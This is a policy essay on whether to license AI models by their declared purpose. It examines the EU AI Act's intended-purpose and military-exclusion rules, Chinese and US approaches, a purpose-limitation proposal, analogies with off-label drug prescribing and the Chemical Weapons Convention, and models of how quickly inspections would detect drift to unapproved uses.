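Developers are few and easy to find, but they may know little about how their models are used day to day, as Anthropic's dealings with the Pentagon showed. A purpose licence suits deployers better because they choose the task, but a regulator would then have to supervise thousands of licence holders. Licensing individual users makes sense mainly where a few trained people need a dangerous function, as with explosives.

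A regulator could also combine these licences. Developers would then serve only deployers that held one, much as pharmacists dispense certain drugs only with a prescription.

### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates most AI systems by their use. It bans a few uses, imposes strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants and many kinds of policing, and places few or no duties on most others. The provider, the company that puts a system on the market, assesses most high-risk systems itself, so the Act is not a full licensing law.

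The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". Authorities look for it in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour.

According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system already on the market so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. This would probably apply to an employer that bought a chatbot for drafting letters and then adapted it to rank job applicants. The original provider must give the new one technical documents, information about known failures and access for testing.

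The original provider escapes this duty to help if it clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer therefore gains from banning high-risk uses, even if it never enforces the ban. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* that some providers of general-purpose systems were already excluding such uses to reduce their exposure. An employer that ignored the ban would still have a provider's duties, but might lack the documents it needed to fulfil them.

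The rule on changed purposes doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the chapter on high-risk systems, which contains the rule, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The chapter now takes effect on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

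The July amendments also added a ban that doesn't depend only on a system's declared purpose. Companies may not sell systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. They also may not sell a system whose design makes such output a foreseeable and reproducible result, unless it has reasonable safeguards. A developer therefore can't avoid the ban by describing its product as a photo editor. Users break the ban only if they use a system for the forbidden purpose.

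General-purpose systems are hard to fit into rules based on intended purpose. In an article reprinted by CEE Legal Matters, Bertuzzi gives the example of OpenAI banning the use of ChatGPT to screen CVs but making an exception for a few valuable clients. Either all of ChatGPT or only the version those clients use might then count as high-risk. Bertuzzi considers the narrower reading more proportionate, but notes that companies could not be sure without official guidance. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, makes the same point in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) about agents, whose purpose can be harder to identify. The Commission has since drafted guidelines that cover both intended purpose and agents, and took comments until 23 June 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026).

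### The military exclusion and the rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems insofar as they are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the July amendments left this exclusion unchanged. The exclusion covers private companies as well as armies, whether or not anyone has modified the system. If an army adopts a civilian translation system for purely military work, that use falls outside the Act and the army takes on no new duties as a provider.

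The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page describes the exempt systems as "exclusively designed" for these purposes. The Act's wording is broader, because use alone can exempt a system. *Recital 24*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the legislators' reasons, including the EU treaty's provisions on national security and the special nature of defence policy.

Police use stays within the EU AI Act unless it serves national security. Verfassungsblog published an analysis in December 2024 arguing that national and public security are hard to tell apart in practice. A face search at a violent protest, for example, could be described as serving either. Even where the Act applies, providers will register high-risk systems for policing and migration in a part of the EU database that the public can't see.

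General-purpose models have separate rules that do not depend on a declared purpose. Since 2 August 2025, developers have had to document these models and give information to companies that build on them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, report incidents and protect them against intruders. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations. The military exclusion mentions systems and not models, so a developer that sells the same model to the public and an army would still seem to have these duties.

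A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model can also become its provider if the modification uses enough computing power. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) puts the threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original. Much less training can change a model's purpose completely. The Chinese researchers who adapted Llama for military questions would have fallen far below the threshold. Meta trained the version they used on about a trillion tokens, which are words and word fragments. If each of the researchers' 100,000 dialogues had 500 tokens, they added 50 million tokens, or 0.005% of the original total.

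The 2026 amendments also gave the Commission's AI Office sole authority over most systems built by the developer of the underlying model. National authorities supervise most of the others. If a bank builds a service on another company's model, for example, the regulator that knows the model best may not be the one that checks how the bank uses it.

### China and the United States

Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services that could influence public opinion to register. A company must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm before it offers the service to the public. A standard from February 2024 calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It also caps refusals at 5% of a set of questions that the model ought to answer. By the end of March 2025, the internet regulator had registered 346 services.

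China's registration requirement is more like a licence to publish than a licence for a stated purpose. The regulator examines the content a service may provide to the public, and a company or institute that develops a model without offering it to the public in China is exempt. An army research institute can therefore adapt a model for its own use without registering it.

The United States has no general federal licence for foundation models and relies mostly on voluntary agreements with developers. A 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That month the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the parameters of the most powerful closed models, but in May it said it would rescind the rule. In September 2025 California passed a law that requires large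 developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but doesn't require them to declare a model's purpose or wait for approval.

### Purpose limitation for models

*Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) contains the most developed proposal for tying models to a purpose. It proposes extending the data-protection principle of purpose limitation to trained models. In the paper's example, a hospital trains a model to detect depression from recordings of volunteers' voices. An insurer could buy the model and use it on people who call its telephone line.

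Data-protection law does little to stop the sale. If the hospital has removed everything that could identify the volunteers, the model contains no personal data, so the General Data Protection Regulation doesn't cover its transfer. The regulation does apply when the insurer analyses a caller, but callers may have to consent to get insurance. Most of the people harmed never gave the hospital any data, so the volunteers' rights can't protect them.

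Under the proposal, the hospital and the insurer would have to follow these steps:

1. **State the purpose.** The developer declares what the model is for, and this must match the purpose for which someone first collected the training data.
2. **Trace the data.** A developer that obtains data elsewhere must find out why the first collector gathered it, even if the data is now anonymous. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call this "backward accountability".
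3. **Assess other uses.** Before training, the developer lists what else people could do with the model, including uses it doesn't intend.
4. **Register.** If any of those uses is high-risk, the developer enters the model in a public database run by a central authority.
5. **Wait before publishing.** A developer that wants to release a registered model openly needs the authority's permission. The authority can order "hosted access" instead, so that people use the model on the developer's servers without receiving a copy.
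6. **Pass on the limit.** Anyone who later uses, changes or republishes the model is bound by its stated purpose.

In a talk at the Oxford Internet Institute, Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2025) explored how to connect this plan to the AI Act's database, with tiers for registering models, monitoring them and restricting their use.

The assessment of other uses is the strongest part of the proposal. Under the AI Act's high-risk rules, a provider's duties depend largely on its own description. Under the proposal, a hospital would have to consider how insurers might use its model before training it. The authority could then choose hosted access while that option was still available.

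Enforcement is the main difficulty. In the 2025 journal version, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier acknowledge that purpose limitation is often impossible to enforce against powerful AI models, and present their shift from data to models as a response. In *AI models*, a heise online interview, Ruschemeier argued that models are easier to regulate than datasets because they need a certain infrastructure. That is true of training a large model, but less so of running a copy. An insurer could also send many questions to a hosted model and train its own model on the answers.

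Models with no single purpose are an even harder problem. Developers train foundation models on text from millions of web pages, which people wrote to sell shoes, argue about football or explain chemistry. A strict reading of the proposal would rule out such training, because no purpose matches all of these. A looser reading might accept "answering questions" as the purpose, but an insurer or an army could do almost anything under that heading. *Purpose Limitation and Machine Learning under the GDPR* (Funta and Kohlenz, 2026) raises a similar doubt about whether "machine learning" is specific enough to count as a purpose. It treats training, testing and applying a model as separate stages, each of which may change the purpose.

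A list of forbidden purposes would suit a general model better. In the interview, Ruschemeier says the European Health Data Space, an EU scheme for sharing medical records, allows broad purposes such as health research but forbids using the data for insurance contracts, credit or advertising. A similar list for a foundation model would not require anyone to predict the model's useful applications.

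### Medicines: approved for one use, prescribed for others

Medical regulators have long approved products for one purpose while allowing others. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for a particular condition, called an indication, after the company shows that the drug is safe and effective for it. Doctors may then prescribe the drug for other conditions if they judge it suitable, which is called off-label prescribing.

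*Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) measured how often doctors prescribed drugs for unapproved uses. It used a 2001 national survey of doctors' visits to compare the recorded uses of 160 common drugs with their approved uses. About 21% of use, or some 150 million cases, was off-label. The share varied widely between drugs, reaching 83% for gabapentin, an epilepsy drug that doctors often prescribed for pain. Strong evidence was lacking for 73% of the off-label use.

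The 21% is a share of all use at one time, so it can't be compared directly with the annual rates at which systems are turned to military or police use. It does show that the approved purpose does not reliably predict use when thousands of independent professionals can choose other uses.

Off-label use is often good medicine, particularly for children and cancer patients, because companies may never have tested their treatments for approval. Eguale and colleagues (2016) could compare side effects from off-label and approved use among 46,000 patients in Quebec because doctors entered the reason for each prescription in an electronic record. The rate of adverse events was 44% higher for off-label use overall, but when strong evidence supported the off-label use, the rate was about the same as for approved use.

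That comparison was possible because the reason for each prescription was recorded. If deployers had to record the task each time they used a model for a new purpose, a regulator could likewise tell harmless new uses from dangerous ones and would not have to ban both.

Medicine also has safeguards that AI lacks. Doctors are licensed, know their patients and may be sued over bad decisions. Manufacturers generally may not promote unapproved uses. In 2009 Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion, largely over off-label marketing. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from advertising a tutoring model to border police, but the police could still use the model if they found it themselves.

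### Chemicals: a ban on purposes

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, takes the opposite approach from a drug approval by allowing most purposes and forbidding one. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against poison gas, and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion.

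Under the criterion, water companies can use chlorine, but filling a bomb with it is a violation, even though chlorine isn't on any of the convention's lists of closely watched chemicals. The criterion also covers substances that nobody has invented yet. The Novichok nerve agent used in an attack in Salisbury, England, in 2018 was already illegal as a weapon, although member states didn't add that family of chemicals to the lists until afterwards.

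States declare their chemical plants each year, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends inspectors. Before the pandemic it carried out about 240 industry inspections a year among some 5,000 sites, or roughly one in twenty. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but none has done so.

The inspectors can use quantity as evidence of purpose. A plant that makes a few kilograms of a nerve-agent ingredient for research looks different from one with ten tonnes in storage. A foundation model has no comparable quantity, since the same file can be used to write school lessons or select targets. The nearest equivalents are records of what people ask the model to do and which other systems it connects to.

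The convention also binds armed forces, whereas the AI Act exempts them. It lets armies use toxic chemicals for purposes that do not depend on their toxicity, such as rocket fuel. An agreement on AI could likewise allow military logistics and forbid weapons that select and kill people without human control. But the convention has not stopped determined violators. Syria joined in 2013, and investigators later found that its air force had kept dropping chlorine.

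### How long a change of use can go unnoticed

An example shows how much inspection a purpose licence would need. Suppose a regulator has licensed 200 deployments, and each year 2% of the compliant ones drift to an unapproved use. Inspectors visit a random 10% of all deployments each year and recognise half the drift they encounter.

- new cases in the first year = 200 × 2% = 4
- chance of finding a given case in a year = 10% × 50% = 5%
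- average time to detection = 1 / 0.05 = 20 years

This example also assumes that a deployment returns to its approved use once inspectors catch it. After five years, about 19 cases would have begun, and inspectors would have found about two. The other 17 would make up nearly 9% of all deployments. Inspectors would report violations in about 4% of their visits, because they miss half the violations at the deployments they visit.

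| Arrangement | Chance of finding a case each year | Average time to detection | Undetected cases after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original inspections | 5% | 20 years | 29 |
| Logs help inspectors recognise 90% of drift | 9% | 11 years | 25 |
| Twice as many inspections | 10% | 10 years | 24 |
| Five times as many inspections | 25% | 4 years | 14 |
| Original inspections, plus automatic log checks that catch 30% of cases a year | 33.5% | 3 years | 11 |
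| Every deployment inspected each year | 50% | 2 years | 8 |

Logs help far more when a regulator checks them continuously than when inspectors read them only during visits, but automatic checks raise false alarms. If they wrongly flag 2% of compliant deployments, the regulator would get about four false alarms and one or two real cases in the first year. Staff could investigate that many, but probably not the alarms from 20,000 deployments.

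Regular renewal can work as well as frequent inspection. If every licence expires after three years and each review catches half of the cases of drift, the first review comes a year and a half after drift begins, on average. Detection takes one more review on average, three years later, so it would take about four and a half years in total, even with no inspections in between.

The 20-year average is based on each inspection having an independent 50% chance of finding a violation. If instead half of the violators hid their use so well that the regulator never learned of it, inspections would find the other half after ten years on average.

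Logging everyone's requests to a model creates its own risk, because police may later want to search the logs, as they did with TraceTogether data. A licensing law would therefore need to specify who may read the logs, what they may contain and when the deployer must delete them.

### Which design the base rates support

Base rates can help a regulator decide how long a licence should last. Suppose it wants at least 90% of licences still to describe the real use when they come up for renewal:

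| Assumed rate of change | Basis | Longest licence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51% a year | Nuclear power programmes | 21 years |
| 1.6% a year | National pandemic apps | 6.5 years |
| 2% a year | The inspection example | 5 years |
| 15% a year | Low estimate for AI developers' military bans | 8 months |

The last figure comes from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, whose bans lasted about four years in total before each company lifted its ban or added an exception. Three changes in four years is a rate of 75% a year, and the exact 95% confidence interval starts at about 15%. Armies had reason to approach these prominent companies, so the rate for developers in general is probably lower. A licence would probably also last longer than a company's own rule, because the holder couldn't change it alone. By comparison, the purpose in Eurodac's founding law lasted twelve and a half years.

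Even so, a range from eight months to 21 years is too wide to justify a long licence with no checks. Three designs deal with this uncertainty differently:

| | Purpose licence alone | Capability rules that assume all uses | Purpose licence with renewal, logs, inspection and withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | Holders keep to the declared use | Someone will try whatever the model can do | Most holders comply and some drift |
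| When the use changes | Nobody may notice | The developer's safeguards already apply | The regulator has several chances to notice and act |
| Open-weight models | The limit is very hard to enforce | Tests can come before release | Works only for deployers the regulator knows |
| Main weakness | False confidence | Little say over particular uses | Cost, and the sensitivity of logs |

Licensing by stated purpose alone has the weakest support. India promised to use the CIRUS reactor only for peaceful purposes, but without inspections the promise lasted less than 14 years. Most nuclear power programmes and pandemic apps did stay in civilian use, but a popular foundation model is cheaper to convert than a reactor and may stay in use longer than a pandemic app.

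Capability rules don't require a forecast of how often uses will change. If a model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, the developer needs safeguards whether uses change at a rate of 1% or 50% a year. But a safety test can't settle whether a police force should search faces at a protest, and a model can pass every test for dangerous knowledge and still sort asylum seekers unfairly. Regulators would have to judge such uses where they happen.

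The evidence therefore supports regulating the release of models by capability and requiring renewable, purpose-specific licences for a limited set of high-stakes deployments. The EU already divides its rules roughly this way, with separate duties for general-purpose models and high-risk uses. However, it does not require approvals to be renewed regularly for most high-risk uses, and its rules do not cover military use.

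The example of 200 separate deployments leaves out decisions that change all of them at once. More inspectors won't help with these decisions, because they are usually public already. A licence could instead require the regulator's consent before a developer widens its terms. A parliament can always change the law, but it could commit itself to a public vote on each new use.

### Models that a supplier can cut off

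Withdrawing a licence protects people only if someone can stop the model from being used. The AI Act defines "withdrawal" as preventing further supply of a system, and "recall" as getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can do both within minutes by closing a customer's account. It can also limit an account to approved tasks and keep the logs that a regulator needs.

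A regulator can stop a company from distributing an open-weight model, but it can't recall copies people have already downloaded. Its main decision comes before release, so it has to consider what any user might do with the model, including people who would never apply for a licence. After release, a purpose licence can still bind hospitals, banks and other deployers that are easy to find and have a lot to lose if they violate it.

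Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that the AI Act encourages open release because it exempts many open-source systems from its rules. They point to Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released openly in December 2023 as negotiators agreed on the exemption. This is weak evidence, since Mistral had already released an open model that September. The exemption also doesn't cover high-risk systems, forbidden uses or systems with special transparency duties.

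Under the July 2026 amendments, a provider must take reasonable corrective measures when users get around its safeguards against intimate images, and what is reasonable depends partly on whether the release was open. This avoids requiring measures the provider can't carry out, but it also means that a provider may have weaker obligations after giving up control of its model. A regulator could balance this by requiring stronger safeguards before an open release.

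A hosted model is harder to cut off once a customer installs it on its own network. A licence for such an installation would need conditions that software can enforce locally, such as a key that expires unless the regulator renews it. Armed forces would object that the key might expire during an operation, and a hospital could reasonably say the same of a model it uses in emergencies.

### The case against licensing

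Most licence holders would comply. In the first year of the example, 196 of the 200 deployments stay within their approved use, but their licence holders still pay for applications, logs and renewals. A large developer can spread these costs over millions of customers, while a small company may give up on getting a licence. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, argue that licences would concentrate the industry in fewer companies. If many services then depend on the same few models, one flaw can affect all of them.

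Licensing is also least effective against the people it most needs to stop, since a criminal group won't apply and a foreign army can use a model from another country. Training costs also fall over time, so a threshold that covers five companies today may soon have to cover thousands. Supporters of licensing can answer that many harmful uses come from police forces, employers and insurers, which obey regulators and can be taken to court.

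New uses may turn out better than the ones a company declared. A tutoring model might also explain medical letters well, and waiting months for approval would delay a low-risk benefit. Licences could reduce such delays by listing forbidden and high-risk purposes and leaving the rest unrestricted. Regulators would also avoid having to judge thousands of harmless applications.

The law already forbids many harmful uses. An employer that rejects disabled applicants may be breaking discrimination law whatever software it uses. For such harms, giving more money to the agencies that enforce current law might do more good than requiring a new licence. This argument is weaker when the harm is secret or, like a death caused by an automated weapon, can't be undone by a lawsuit.

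### When the licensor is also the customer

A government that licenses models may also want to use them for war, policing or intelligence. It could grant itself exceptions that it would refuse to a company. It could also use the licence as a threat, much as the Pentagon used its power over suppliers against Anthropic. A government that controlled licences could have threatened Anthropic's civilian business more directly, for example by delaying the licence renewal for a model that hospitals use.

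American nuclear regulation offers a partial remedy. The Atomic Energy Commission built nuclear weapons, promoted civilian nuclear power and licensed reactors. Critics argued that it could not regulate an industry it was trying to expand, and in 1974 Congress moved licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

A separate agency would still need authority over the government's own use. The EU's AI Office is separate from any army, but the AI Act gives it no power over purely military systems. A legislature could close part of this gap by setting a few purpose limits that also bind the armed forces, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, and by letting courts review any refusal to renew a licence.

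Some military uses will have to stay secret. The law could still require the defence ministry to tell an inspector with security clearance about each exception, and to publish the number of exceptions every year. The public would then know roughly how often civilian models were put to military use, without learning which operations they served.
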